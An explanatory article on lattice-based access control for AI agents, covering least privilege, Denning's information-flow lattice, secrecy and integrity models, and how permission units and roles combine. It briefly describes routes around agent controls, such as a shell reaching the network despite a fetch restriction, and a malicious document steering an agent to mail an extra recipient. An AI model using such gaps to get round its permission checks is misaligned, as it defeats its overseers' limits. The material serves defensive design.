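# Lattice-based access control for AI agents: when combining permission sets gives least privilege

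## Agent permissions and the mathematics of ordering them

Lattice-based access control is a method of deciding what users and programs may do in a computer system. It arranges permissions, or labels on data, in a lattice, a mathematical order in which any two elements have a unique greatest element below both and a unique least element above both. Combining two sets of rights therefore always gives a single result. Dorothy Denning and others developed the method in the 1970s to control where secret information could flow. Designers of AI agents have since used the same mathematics to work out what an agent may do when a user delegates to it, when it passes part of the work to another agent, and when rules from an employer and a software vendor apply at once. The usual aim is least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the rights its job requires.

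### How an agent acts

A language model on its own only produces text. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes the harness, the program around the model that turns this text into action. The harness sends the model a prompt and reads the reply. If the reply contains a tool call, a request to run a tool (such as a file reader, shell or mail client) with particular arguments, the harness can run the tool, add the result to the conversation and prompt the model again. This repeats until the task ends or something stops it.

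Joshi treats the model as untrusted, so a tool call is only a request. The harness's permission layer decides whether the call may run, sometimes by asking a person for approval. The operating system then enforces a sandbox that limits what a running command can reach.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) defines an agent as a language model with tools, credentials and an objective, which chooses its own actions to pursue that objective. The agent's authority comes either from a user who delegates to it or from an identity that an organisation issues to it. In both cases the authority stays fixed after it is issued, and the part of the agent that plans the work cannot inspect it.

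### What the permissions look like

Claude Code, a coding agent, is a convenient example because Anthropic documents it in detail. A permission rule consists of a tool name and an optional pattern in parentheses. `Bash` covers every shell command, while `Bash(git log *)` covers only `git log` commands. `Read(./.env)` names a file, `WebFetch(domain:example.com)` names a web host, and `Agent(Explore)` names a sub-agent, a second agent that the first may start. Each rule goes into a list of things to allow, ask about or deny. Claude Code, not the model, enforces the rules, so an instruction in the prompt can change what the model attempts but not what the program permits. According to Anthropic, permission modes set the baseline, and rules are added on top to approve or block particular tools.

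For outside services, the permission is usually a scope, a named bundle of rights on an access token, such as "may send mail". Other systems grant permissions by location. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), an environment for scientific workflows, agents need no approval for read-only actions or for edits to files in the user's project directories. The system always prompts the user before an agent writes anywhere else in the home directory, because the write could change the agent's own permission settings. It also prompts before an agent submits a workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation of routine commands.

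All of this fits one general form. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a harness for embedding in other software, writes the permission decision as a function

D(tool, arguments, state, policy) → ALLOW, PROMPT or DENY.

For a fixed state and policy, the actions for which the answer is ALLOW form a set. Its members are *atomic permissions*, the smallest actions that the system can allow or refuse separately. The atomic permissions that an agent holds make up its *permission set*, and the mathematics below combines these sets.

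One of two things this simplification loses is the PROMPT outcome, which puts a condition on a permission instead of simply granting or denying it. This outcome may be less useful than it appears. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a vendor whose users approved 93% of the permission prompts from its coding agent. People do distinguish between requests to some extent. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 69.2% of survey respondents said they were less likely to grant permission to delete files. But the same study found practices ranging from careful review to blanket approval.

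The other loss concerns overlap between tools. Anthropic warns that restricting the WebFetch tool does not by itself cut off the network, since an agent with a shell can still run `curl` and reach any address. An agent with an unconfined shell can therefore fetch web pages even if its permission set omits "fetch web pages". The set has to record what the agent can do by any route. Otherwise, the algebra will correctly combine sets that misstate what the agent can do.

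### Least privilege

The classic statement of the principle of least privilege is in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which sets out eight design principles. They write that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or an error. It also reduces the number of ways privileged programs can interact and leaves fewer programs to audit if someone misuses a privilege.

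Their principle of *fail-safe defaults* means starting from no access and identifying the conditions that permit it, because a mistake in such a scheme tends to refuse legitimate access, and somebody soon notices. Their principle of *complete mediation* means checking every access to every object for authority, which the unconfined shell fails to do.

Least privilege per task was never practical for human staff because nobody could reset an employee's rights at the start of each job, so companies assigned rights by role. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents remove this obstacle because the task arrives as machine-readable text, and software can compute a permission set when the task is assigned. This argument does not address a difficulty that Wei and Xiong (2026) describe in *Access Control for Agentic AI*. Least privilege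 presumes a known set of needs, but an agent's needs depend on a plan it has not yet chosen. This probably matters more for a request like "find out why margins fell" than for a nightly job that compares the same two ledgers and has much the same needs each time.

### The running example

Take a company whose finance department uses agents, and suppose that only five atomic permissions exist:

| Letter | Permission |
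| --- | --- |
| L | read the ledger |
| C | read contracts |
| W | fetch web pages |
| S | send mail outside the company |
| D | write an internal draft |

Each of the five permissions is either in an agent's set or not, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible permission sets, from the empty set ∅ to {L, C, W, S, D}. Each added permission doubles the number, so twenty permissions give more than a million sets. This growth is not a problem in practice, because a program can combine two sets without listing the others.

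### Order, bounds, meet and join

A *partial order* is a relation ≤ that is reflexive, antisymmetric and transitive. For permission sets, P ≤ Q means that every permission in P is also in Q, so ≤ is set inclusion.

- *Reflexivity*: P ≤ P. An agent that passes on exactly what it holds has not exceeded its authority.
- *Antisymmetry*: if P ≤ Q and Q ≤ P, then P = Q. Two grants that contain each other are the same grant.
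- *Transitivity*: if P ≤ Q and Q ≤ R, then P ≤ R. A sub-agent within its parent's limits, where the parent is within the user's limits, is within the user's limits too.

A permission system needs such an order to test whether one grant exceeds another. The order is only partial because many pairs have no ranking. {W} has one member and {L, C} has two, but neither contains the other, so neither is lower. Most pairs of different sets in the example, 285 of 496, are incomparable in this way. (If P ≤ Q, each of the five permissions is in neither set, in Q only, or in both, which gives 3⁵ = 243 ordered pairs. Subtracting the 32 in which P = Q leaves 211 comparable pairs.) The order also doesn't measure danger. It places {S} below {S, D}, but it does not rank outside mail against internal drafts.

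A *lower bound* of P and Q is a set that lies below both, so an agent holding it can do only things that both P and Q permit. An *upper bound* lies above both, so an agent holding it can do anything that either set permits.

Two permission sets P and Q usually have several lower bounds and several upper bounds, and a system has to pick one. The *meet*, written P ∧ Q, is their greatest lower bound. It keeps every permission the two sets share, so it restricts no more than necessary. The *join*, P ∨ Q, is their least upper bound, which includes the abilities of both sets and no others.

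For plain sets of permissions P and Q, the meet is the intersection, P ∩ Q. It lies inside both sets, and any set that lies inside both contains only permissions they share, so it also lies inside P ∩ Q. Similarly, the join is the union, P ∪ Q, because it contains both sets and any set that contains both must also contain P ∪ Q.

Suppose one finance agent holds P = {L, C, D} and another holds Q = {C, W, D}. Their lower bounds are ∅, {C}, {D} and {C, D}. The last of these contains the other three, so

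P ∧ Q = {C, D}.

Only two sets contain both P and Q, namely {L, C, W, D} and the full set of five. The smaller is the join:

P ∨ Q = {L, C, W, D}.

Two permission sets have at most one least upper bound and at most one greatest lower bound. The textbook chapter *Lattices* proves this for least upper bounds, and the same argument works for greatest lower bounds. If two sets were both greatest lower bounds, each would have to lie below the other, and by antisymmetry they would be equal. Two servers that compute a meet from the same inputs must therefore agree.

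That proof depends on the word "greatest". Nation's *Notes on Lattice Theory* distinguishes a greatest element, which lies above all the others, from a maximal element, which only has nothing above it. If a system offered only the grants ∅, {L} and {C}, then {L} and {C} would both be maximal and there would be no greatest grant. An administrator who asked for "the largest grant available" would get two candidates and no rule for choosing between them.

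### The lattice and its laws

A *lattice* is a partially ordered set in which every pair of elements has a meet and a join. A *bounded* lattice also has a lowest and a highest element. The 32 permission sets form a bounded lattice, with ∅ at the bottom and {L, C, W, S, D} at the top. Fail-safe defaults require starting from the empty set, before anyone has granted anything. The top set is the identity for meet, so taking the meet of any policy with one that restricts nothing leaves the first policy unchanged.

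The top of the lattice can be smaller than the set of all permissions. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) states that agents' capability sets form a lattice under inclusion, and defines the top as everything held by the principal at the start of the delegation chain. If the finance user cannot send outside mail, the lattice for that user's agents shrinks to the 16 subsets of {L, C, W, D}. The elements can also be access levels instead of sets. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) gives each resource an access level, ordered from none through read and write to admin, with the lower of two levels as their meet and the higher as their join.

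Meet and join obey several laws, and the laws are much of what makes them attractive to engineers.

| Law | Statement | Use in a permission system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Idempotence | P ∧ P = P and P ∨ P = P | Applying the same policy twice, after a retry for instance, changes nothing. |
| Commutativity | P ∧ Q = Q ∧ P and P ∨ Q = Q ∨ P | The result does not depend on which policy the system loaded first. |
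| Associativity | P ∧ (Q ∧ R) = (P ∧ Q) ∧ R, and the same for ∨ | Separate services can each combine part of a long chain, in any grouping. |

A permission belongs to the intersection of a list of sets when it belongs to every set, and to the union when it belongs to at least one. Neither condition depends on the order, grouping or repetition of the sets. Sandhu notes in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* that the join of security labels extends from two labels to any number because it is associative and commutative.

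Both operations are also *monotone*, meaning that if P ≤ P′, then P ∧ Q ≤ P′ ∧ Q and P ∨ Q ≤ P′ ∨ Q. Taking a permission away from one party therefore never adds a permission to the combined result.

Nation proves that the order and the operations determine each other, with P ≤ Q exactly when P ∧ Q = P. A harness can therefore check a requested grant by intersecting it with the limit. If the result differs from the request, the request includes permissions outside the limit. For example, intersecting a request for {L, W} with a limit of {L, C, D} gives {L}, so W is the excess.

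All of this requires every subset of permissions to be available. Real products often offer only some subsets, as named scopes or roles, and Sandhu warns that an arbitrary selection from a lattice is not necessarily a lattice.

### A well-defined answer and the least answer

A lattice guarantees that any two permission sets have a unique combination. It doesn't guarantee that this combination is the smallest set of permissions a task needs, because none of the definitions so far involve a task.

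To bring the task in, write N for its *need set*, the atomic permissions that the task requires. A grant is sufficient if it contains N, and the least sufficient grant is N itself. A meet or a join gives least privilege only if it happens to equal N. Keep the two agents from before, with P = {L, C, D} and Q = {C, W, D}, and vary the work:

| Task | Need set | Meet {C, D} | Join {L, C, W, D} |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
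| Draft a summary of the contracts | {C, D} | exact | L and W surplus |
| Check contract prices against the ledger and draft a note | {L, C, D} | L missing | W surplus |
| The same check, with public price lists as well | {L, C, W, D} | L and W missing | exact |
| Draft a reminder from text in the request | {D} | C surplus | L, C and W surplus |

The meet and the join are well-defined in every row, but each is the least sufficient grant in only one row, and neither is in the second and fourth rows. No operation that takes only the agents' existing permissions, P and Q, as input can return the need set of every task, because P and Q are the same in every row while the need set changes.

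Intersecting permission sets does not by itself give least privilege, which is easy to miss in the literature on agents. The five-plane architecture, for example, defines the effective capability set of a delegation chain as the intersection of all the sets in the chain. This is correct and provides a valuable guarantee that no agent in the chain can gain a permission that an earlier member lacked. But if every member holds far too many permissions, the intersection is also far too large.

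The meet gives least privilege when one of its inputs already describes the task. Let K be a *ceiling*, the most that an agent may receive from whoever delegates to it. If N ≤ K, then N ∧ K = N. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network company Cloudflare, uses intersection in roughly this way. When a task starts, an access engine intersects an approved task template with the authority of the user and of the agent service, then applies the resource owners' policies. The template supplies the information about the task that the other inputs lack, so the result can only be as tight as the template. If a template lists {L, C, W, D} and the user holds {L, C, S, D}, the intersection is {L, C, D}, which still includes L, a permission the contract summary doesn't need. Silverlock acknowledges that somebody has to decide what "least" means, and that policy owners may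 grant too much to avoid support tickets.

If the need set N does not fit under the ceiling K, N ∧ K is smaller than N and the agent cannot finish its task. This is the intended result, and the remedy is a new authorisation or a refusal. In Silverlock's design, broader authority always requires a newly authorised task.

Even the need set can include more than the task requires if it comes from the agent's plan. Wei and Xiong compare two ways of producing the same report: one drafts it locally from approved records, and the other sends those records to a hosted analysis service. In the example's notation, the local plan needs {L, D}, and the hosted plan, if it sends the records by mail, needs {L, S, D}. A grant of {L, S, D} exactly matches the hosted plan but is excessive for the report, which can be produced without outside mail.

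A least-privilege grant can still be dangerous. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) observes that each permission in a chain of actions can look harmless while the whole chain creates a risk that reviewing permissions one at a time would miss. For example, an agent that must read the ledger and answer a supplier by mail needs both L and S. No smaller grant is enough for the task, but these two permissions also let the agent mail out the ledger.

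## Denning's lattice of information flow and what it assumes

Stopping an agent from mailing out a ledger that it may read requires rules about where the contents may go after the agent has read them. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) gave the standard theory of such rules. Most access controls of the time checked each access separately and ignored the paths that information could take through a series of permitted accesses. Denning cites a proof by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman that, in general, it may be undecidable whether an access right will leak to a given process. Denning sought restrictions under which the security of a system would be easy to decide.

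### The model

The model has five components:

- *Objects* hold information. An object can be a file, a memory segment or a single program variable, and users can count as objects too.
- *Processes* cause all movement of information between objects.
- *Security classes* sort information by how the system must protect it. Each object has a class, which serves as its label. Some labels are fixed and others change with the object's contents.
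- The *flow relation*, written →, is the policy. A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B.
- The *class-combining operator* takes the classes of two inputs and gives the class of anything computed from them. Denning writes it ⊕, but it turns out to be a join, so the symbol ∨ will do.

Information flows from object a to object b whenever information associated with a affects the value of b. The system is secure if no sequence of operations can cause a flow that violates the relation →. So when a process computes a value from several objects and stores it in b, → must permit flow from the combined class of those objects to the class of b. The model leaves out covert channels, such as one process signalling to another by slowing down the whole machine.

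### The four assumptions

Denning makes four assumptions. She argues that each one either follows from what information flow means or costs no generality.

1. *The flow relation is a partial order.* It is reflexive because the statement `a := a` is harmless. It is transitive because the program `b := a; c := b` moves information from a to c, so a policy that permitted both steps and forbade `c := a` would contradict itself. It is antisymmetric because if two classes may each flow into the other, one of them is redundant.
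2. *There are finitely many classes.* This is true of any practical system.
3. *There is a lowest class*, ⊥, which may flow into every other. Constants can go there.
4. *The combining operator is a least upper bound, and every pair of classes has one.* A must be able to flow into A ∨ B. Otherwise a policy could permit `c := a + b` and forbid `c := a`, although running the permitted statement with b = 0 has the same effect as the forbidden one. The bound is the least because, if A and B may each flow into C, a program can copy both into objects of class C and multiply them there. So A ∨ B must be able to flow into C as well.

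These arguments are good but not conclusive. Sandhu gives a sensible policy that breaks transitivity, in which secret data may flow to a program that sanitises it, and from that program to public files, but may not flow to public files directly. The fourth assumption also requires that any two classes of information can be combined and the result given a label. This fails under a policy that isolates every class from every other, because such a policy has no label for a mixture.

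The assumptions imply that every pair of classes also has a greatest lower bound, or meet, although none of them states this directly. For any classes A and B, let S be the set of all classes that may flow into both. S is finite and contains ⊥, so joining its members two at a time gives a least upper bound M for the whole set. Every member of S may flow into A, so A is also an upper bound of S, and therefore M → A. M → B for the same reason. M is therefore in S, and every other member of S may flow into M, which makes M the meet, A ∧ B. Similarly, the join of all the classes is a highest class.

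The proof needs both a finite set of classes and a lowest class. Suppose there are only three classes, A, B and H, and the only flows between different classes are A → H and B → H. Every pair has a join, but A and B have no common lower bound. Adding a lowest class ⊥ gives them one. If the system also had an endless rising sequence of classes below both A and B, they would have common lower bounds but no greatest one.

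### A lattice of twelve labels

Suppose the company with the finance agents labels each piece of data with one of three levels (public, internal or secret) and any subset of two categories (finance and legal). That gives 3 × 4 = 12 labels.

| Data | Label |
| --- | --- |
| Mail to outsiders | (public, ∅) |
| Ledger | (internal, {finance}) |
| Board minutes | (secret, ∅) |
| Legal department's folder | (secret, {legal}) |
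| File on a tax lawsuit | (secret, {finance, legal}) |

Data may flow from one label to another if the level does not fall and no category disappears. The join takes the higher level and the union of the categories, and the meet takes the lower level and the intersection. For the ledger and the board minutes,

(internal, {finance}) ∨ (secret, ∅) = (secret, {finance})

(internal, {finance}) ∧ (secret, ∅) = (internal, ∅).

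A summary of the ledger and the minutes therefore gets the label (secret, {finance}). The label (secret, {finance, legal}) would also be safe, but it would shut out finance staff who have no legal clearance. *Examples of Lattices in Computer Security Models*, a note in the US National Security Agency's *Cryptologic Quarterly*, explains that choosing the least upper bound prevents this kind of overclassification. The meet is the highest label whose data may flow into both the ledger and the minutes. Data from an internal notice with no category, for example, may flow into both.

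The summary may go into the lawsuit file, because the level stays at secret and {finance} ⊆ {finance, legal}. The ledger may not go into the legal department's folder, even though the folder has a higher level, because the folder lacks the finance category. The ledger may not go into outside mail either, whatever permissions the agent holds.

In practice, organisations use few of the possible labels. Sandhu describes a military scheme with four levels and eight categories, which allows 1,024 labels. Only 21 were in use, and those 21 happened to form a lattice by themselves.

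### What joins and meets make possible

By the definition of a least upper bound, several sources may all flow into a destination exactly when their join may. A system can therefore keep one running label for everything a process has read, and make one comparison when the process writes. The meet does the same for several destinations. If a process of class p reads objects of classes A₁, …, Aₘ and writes objects of classes B₁, …, Bₙ, then all the flows are secure when

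A₁ ∨ … ∨ Aₘ → p → B₁ ∧ … ∧ Bₙ.

Meets also help catch information flows that occur even when no assignment runs. Suppose b starts at 1 and a program runs `if a = 0 then b := 0`. Afterwards, anyone who reads b can tell whether a was zero, even if the assignment never ran. Denning calls this an *implicit flow*. A compiler can catch it by taking the meet of the classes of all the objects that the branch might change and checking that the condition's class may flow into that meet.

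Catching implicit flows is harder when labels change as the program runs. The natural rule is to raise an object's label whenever more sensitive information flows into it, but this program, which Denning takes from Fenton, defeats the rule:

`b := false; c := false`
`if not a then c := true`
`if not c then b := true`

Suppose a is secret, and b and c start with the lowest label. If a is true, the first test fails, so c stays false and keeps its low label. The second test then succeeds, so b becomes true, and it also keeps its low label because it depended only on c. If a is false, c becomes true and its label rises to secret, but the second test fails, so b stays false with a low label. Either way b ends up equal to a, and anyone may read it. Because the leak comes from the assignment that did not happen, Denning has the compiler find every object that a branch could have changed and insert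 instructions that raise those labels whether or not the branch runs.

### Deriving a lattice from another policy

A company's policy may not be a lattice. Suppose the ledger and the contracts may each flow into both the board pack and the audit file, and the policy allows no other flows between different classes. The ledger and the contracts then have two upper bounds, but neither bound may flow into the other, so the ledger and the contracts have no join.

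Denning, Denning and Graham (1976), in *On the Derivation of Lattice Structured Information Flow Policies*, show how to repair any policy whose classes are finite in number and whose flow relation is reflexive and transitive. Their method replaces each class x with the set f(x) of all the classes that may flow into it, including x itself:

| Class x | f(x) |
| --- | --- |
| Ledger | {ledger} |
| Contracts | {contracts} |
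| Board pack | {ledger, contracts, board} |
| Audit file | {ledger, contracts, audit} |

Set inclusion now reproduces the policy exactly. If x → y, then by transitivity anything that may flow into x may also flow into y, so f(x) ⊆ f(y). Conversely, if f(x) ⊆ f(y), then x belongs to f(y) because x always belongs to f(x), so x → y.

The method then adds the empty set and the set of all classes. For each pair, it intersects all the available sets that contain both members and adds the result if it is missing. Here, the ledger and the contracts give {ledger, contracts}. Once that set is added, every pair has a join.

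Among the added labels, {ledger, contracts} marks a draft that mixes the two sources before anyone has decided which file it is for. The empty set marks information that may go anywhere. The full set marks a mixture of the board pack and the audit file. No original class may receive this mixture. Adding these labels allows no new flow between the original classes.

In a larger example, Denning and colleagues start with ten classes, three of which form a cycle and collapse into one. The repair needs only four extra sets. The example also shows that a join need not be a union. Data from classes 1 and 2 can flow together only into the collapsed classes, 5 to 7, or into higher classes. A mixture of the two therefore gets the label {1, 2, 5, 6, 7}, and the method does not need to add {1, 2}.

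### The case against requiring a lattice

Logrippo (2024) argues in *The order-theoretical foundation for data flow security* that the repair is unnecessary. The paper starts from the channels through which entities in a network can send data directly. One entity can reach another if a chain of channels leads from the first to the second. Entities that can reach each other form one group, and each group's label is the set of names of all the entities whose data can reach it. Data can then flow from x to y exactly when the label of x's group is a subset of the label of y's group. This holds for any finite network, and standard algorithms compute the labels in polynomial time.

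These are essentially the sets f(x) that Denning and colleagues construct. The disagreement is over their next step, which adds sets that belong to no existing class. Logrippo (2025), in *Security theory for data flow and access control*, calls these "void labels" and objects to them for several reasons. They may contradict the organisation's policy. A network that changes often, such as one linking moving vehicles, would need labels added again after every change. A department may lack the lattice structure that the whole company has. When two organisations merge, the union of their lattices is not a lattice until someone adds more labels.

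Logrippo illustrates the first objection with a company whose sales data passes through processing centres to two analysis centres, A1 and A2. Company policy forbids either analysis centre from getting the other's results. According to Logrippo, a join of A1 and A2 would mean adding an entity that can know the data of both.

This seems too strong, because a label is not an entity. Denning notes that the highest class need not contain any objects, and a label that nobody holds gives nobody access. Sandhu handles Chinese Wall policies, which keep a consultant from seeing competing clients' data, with a top label that no user is cleared for. The extra label still changes what programs can do, because it lets them mix the results of A1 and A2 into something nobody may read, which the system would otherwise have to refuse. An administrator could also give someone the extra clearance by mistake.

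In the argument about mergers, Logrippo states that unions of partial orders are partial orders. That is true if the two organisations have no entities in common. If they share two entities, x and y, and data flows from x to y in one organisation and from y to x in the other, the union contains a cycle. Logrippo's method would then put x and y in one group and recompute the labels. *Only Connect, Securely* (Bhardwaj and Prasad, 2019) instead leaves each organisation's lattice as it is and links the two with a Lagois connection, a pair of order-preserving translations under which data sent across and back never returns with a lower label.

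Without the extra labels, a system cannot label mixed data before it knows the destination. This matters little if data only moves between known entities, because the system can check each source against the destination separately. But without {ledger, contracts}, the only labels that cover the draft combining the ledger and the contracts are those of the board pack and the audit file, and choosing either one prevents the draft from going into the other. The system could attach a list of sources to the draft and check them all later, but such lists combine by union, which then serves as the join.

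Logrippo accepts that some applications may need unique joins and meets. An agent probably needs them if it reads several sources into one conversation before deciding where to send its answer.

### Secrecy and integrity

An ordering of labels becomes an access control when rules tie it to reading and writing. Sandhu presents simplified versions of the two best-known sets of rules. The Bell-LaPadula model protects secrecy, and the Biba model protects integrity, which means keeping untrustworthy information from contaminating trusted information. Both models label objects and *subjects*, which are running programs.

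| | A subject may read an object only if | A subject may write an object only if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bell–LaPadula | the subject's label is at or above the object's | the subject's label is at or below the object's |
| Biba, with high integrity at the top | the subject's label is at or below the object's | the subject's label is at or above the object's |

The Bell–LaPadula rules apply on top of ordinary permissions, and users cannot switch them off. Sandhu explains the need for them with three users. Tom lets Dick read a private file but does not let Harry read it. Dick uses a text editor that Harry supplied, which secretly copies the file and gives Harry access to the copy. Every access is within Dick's permissions. If Tom's file is secret and Harry's clearance is lower, the rules stop the leak, because a program that can read the secret file can only write at secret or above. The rules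 would not stop the leak if Harry also had secret clearance.

The writing rule applies to programs, since the model assumes people will not leak what they know. Someone with secret clearance can write a public document by logging in at the public level, where their programs cannot read secrets. The rule also lets a program running at the public level overwrite a secret file, so some systems allow a program to write only at its own level.

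Biba's rules reverse the Bell–LaPadula rules for reading and writing, so a program that reads an untrusted web page cannot then write to a trusted ledger. If low integrity is placed at the top of the order, the two sets of rules become identical. Sandhu concludes that there is no fundamental difference between the two models.

Secrecy and integrity need separate labels, because a program with a single label for both could read and write only at exactly that label. If the integrity order is reversed, the pairs of labels form a single lattice, with secret but untrusted data at the top and public but trusted data at the bottom.

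Logrippo points out that Bell and La Padula's 1976 report never mentions lattices and includes an example that is not a lattice. The reading and writing rules don't require joins, so they work on any partial order.

### Labels and permission sets point in opposite directions

Denning's order ranks data by where it may flow, while the order on permission sets ranks agents by what they may do. Both can form lattices of sets, and many papers use the same symbols for them, so it is easy to apply the wrong operation.

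The trouble is clearest when a label lists the people who may read the data. Suppose finance staff and auditors may read the ledger, and lawyers and auditors may read the contracts. A report that draws on both may go only to people who may read both:

{finance, audit} ∩ {legal, audit} = {audit}.

Mixed data always gets the join of its sources' labels. Each label here is a set of readers, so the join is the intersection of those sets. The order by restrictiveness is the reverse of set inclusion, because a label with fewer readers is higher. The set of all readers is at the bottom and the empty set is at the top.

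| What the set contains | Moving up the order means | Meet | Join |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permissions of an agent | the agent can do more | intersection | union |
| Categories of data | the data may go to fewer places | intersection | union |
| Allowed readers of data | the data may go to fewer people | union | intersection |

A programmer who reused a `join` function written for permission sets would compute the report's readers as {finance, legal, audit}, which would show the ledger to the lawyers. Setting a label too low leaks data, whereas an agent with too few permissions fails safely.

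Some labels mix both kinds of set. In *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997), each piece of data has a set of owners, and each owner lists the readers it accepts. The join takes the union of the owners and, for each owner, the intersection of the reader lists. If one owner accepts r₁ and r₂, and another accepts r₂ and r₃, only r₂ may read the result. Any owner can later relax its own list but not another owner's. The labels also have a meet, but Myers and Liskov found little use for it in describing computation.

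Ren, Acay and Myers (2025), in *An Algebraic Approach to Asymmetric Delegation and Polymorphic Label Inference (Technical Report)*, define both orders on the same labels, so the difference is explicit. A label is a pair ⟨p, q⟩, in which p is the authority needed to read the data and q the authority needed to influence it. One order compares labels by authority, and the other by where data may flow. The join in the flow order is

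⟨p₁, q₁⟩ ⊔ ⟨p₂, q₂⟩ = ⟨p₁ ∧ p₂, q₁ ∨ q₂⟩.

In this notation, p₁ ∧ p₂ is the combined authority of the two parties and q₁ ∨ q₂ is the authority they have in common. Reading a value computed from Alice's and Bob's secrets thus requires the authority of both, while either alone could have influenced it. A join in the flow order applies ∧ to one half of the label and ∨ to the other.

Under the Bell–LaPadula rules, raising an agent's label expands what it can read and shrinks what it can write, so a designer cannot treat a higher clearance as a larger set of permissions. For example, an agent running at (internal, {finance}) can read the ledger but cannot send outside mail, which is labeled (public, ∅), while an agent running at (public, ∅) can send the mail but cannot read the ledger. The finance agent has the higher label, but neither agent's permission set contains the other's.

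## Choosing the units of permission and checking that they combine

The finance example started with five atomic permissions and assumed the system could grant any subset of them. In practice, a designer has to choose the atomic permissions and then check that the grants the product offers still combine.

### What a permission can refer to

Suppose a finance agent should mail a contract summary only to Alice, who works for a supplier. The permission could refer to a tool, a tool with particular arguments, a resource or an effect.

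| Unit | Grant for this task | In its favour | What it hides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole tool | use `send_mail` | The list is short, and the harness already has it. | who gets the mail and what it contains |
| Tool plus arguments | use `send_mail`, to Alice only | The harness can check it on the call itself. | other routes to the same result |
| Resource | create messages in Alice's mail thread | One rule covers every route that the system checks. | consequences beyond the named resource |
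| Effect | disclose the summary to Alice | It matches what the user wants to limit. | mistakes in the description of what a tool does |

Whole tools are the easiest unit to administer. Google's *MCP Reference* lists the tools that Gmail offers to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside services. An administrator could quickly review this list, which includes tools such as `create_label` and `unlabel_message`. But one tool can do quite different things. According to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, `list_drafts` normally returns only each draft's identifiers, recipients and date, but one optional argument makes it also return the subject and full text, and a rule that allows the tool allows both uses. Google also attaches hints to each tool, such as whether it is read-only, but each hint applies to the whole tool, and most client programs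 treat the hints as untrusted.

Tool names work even less well as units of permission when agents can write their own tools. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) therefore separates the actions an agent can see from the resources it may affect. In this design, an agent can add a tool without gaining authority over existing files, because the runtime checks permission when an operation accesses a file.

Rules on a tool's arguments are more precise. Progent, a system for restricting agents' tool calls, can limit a mail tool to particular recipients. Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, object that each rule applies to only one tool. If the agent also has a browser, it can open webmail and write to someone else, so the administrator needs another rule for the browser.

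AC4A attaches permissions to resources instead. Each application arranges its resources in a tree, and a permission pairs a place in the tree with an action. For example, `Year(2026)::Month(June)` with the action *read* lets an agent read the calendar for June 2026. When the agent makes a call, a function supplied by the application uses the arguments to determine which permissions the call requires. For web pages, a configuration file links parts of the page to the same resources, and AC4A hides the parts that the agent may not see. In Sharma and Grossman's test on Outlook Calendar, an agent with read access to June could not read July or add an event on 29 June through either the calendar's API or the browser.

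Sharma and Grossman consider the mapping from calls and page elements to resources AC4A's most significant practical limitation. If the calendar's mapping function returns January for a call that reads up to mid-February, AC4A enforces the wrong requirement. Unmapped page elements stay visible, which is the opposite of a fail-safe default. Even with a correct mapping, an agent with access only to this week can learn something about next week from an event marked "weekly".

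Wei and Xiong propose granting effects. An effect specifies an action, such as reading, disclosing or spending, the resource and, where relevant, the recipients and the amount. Each call c has an *effect contract* κ(c), a set that should include every effect the call could have. If the agent's grant is a set of effects G, the call may run only if κ(c) ⊆ G. Mailing the summary to Bob has the contract {disclose(summary → Bob)}. If a malicious document causes the agent to copy Bob in, the call fails because the grant allows disclosure only to Alice.

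The guarantee holds if each contract includes all of its call's real effects and every effect passes through a checkpoint that applies the rule. Any effect e that occurs then comes from some permitted call c, so e ∈ κ(c) ⊆ G.

The contracts are hard to obtain. If a mail service can only certify that sending may disclose anything to anyone, a grant for Alice alone blocks even mail to Alice. The administrator could widen the grant to all recipients, but that amounts to permission for the whole tool. If outsiders cannot inspect a service's workings, somebody has to assemble its contract from its declarations, its observed behaviour and changes between versions. A contract that omits an effect breaks the guarantee without any visible error. Wei and Xiong have not measured a deployed system, so effect contracts remain a design whose overhead in practice is unknown.

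Resources are probably the most practical unit for an application whose developer will maintain the mapping. Effects are a better unit for permissions to disclose data or spend money, because the harm depends on who receives the data or how much is spent. A designer can mix units, but must then check that the resulting grants combine.

### Roles and bundles that do not combine

An *expressible grant* is a permission set that the system can specify with its scopes, roles or patterns. All subsets of the permissions together form a lattice whatever the unit of permission, but the meet (intersection) or join (union) of two expressible grants may not be expressible.

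Suppose the finance system has four roles, and an agent can hold only one at a time:

{L}, {C}, {L, C, S}, {L, C, D}.

A task that compares the ledger with the contracts needs {L, C}. Two roles cover it, one that adds outside mail and another that adds internal drafts. Neither role contains the other, so the task has no least role.

The two larger roles also have no meet among the available roles. Their intersection is {L, C}, but no role has exactly those permissions. The roles contained in both are {L} and {C}, and neither contains the other. A system that must give an agent a role within both larger ones can therefore let it read the ledger or the contracts, but not both.

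Allowing agents to hold several roles solves both problems here, because {L} and {C} together give {L, C}. It does not solve them in general. Suppose instead that the system offers two bundles, {L, C} and {L, D}, which an agent may combine. The expressible grants are

∅, {L, C}, {L, D}, {L, C, D}.

Every pair now has a join, which is its union. But a task that only reads the ledger needs {L}, and two minimal grants cover it, {L, C} and {L, D}. Again, neither is least. Each gives the agent a permission the task doesn't need, either to read contracts or to write drafts.

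These four grants nevertheless form a lattice. The meet of {L, C} and {L, D} is the empty set, because that is the greatest expressible grant below both. This meet is smaller than their intersection, {L}, so a designer who checks only that the grants form a lattice will miss the ambiguity.

### The closure test

The property to check is *closure under intersection*, which means that the intersection of any two expressible grants is also an expressible grant.

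**Proposition.** Let U be a finite set of atomic permissions, and let 𝒢 be a collection of expressible grants that includes U. Every need set N ⊆ U has a least covering grant in 𝒢 exactly when 𝒢 is closed under intersection.

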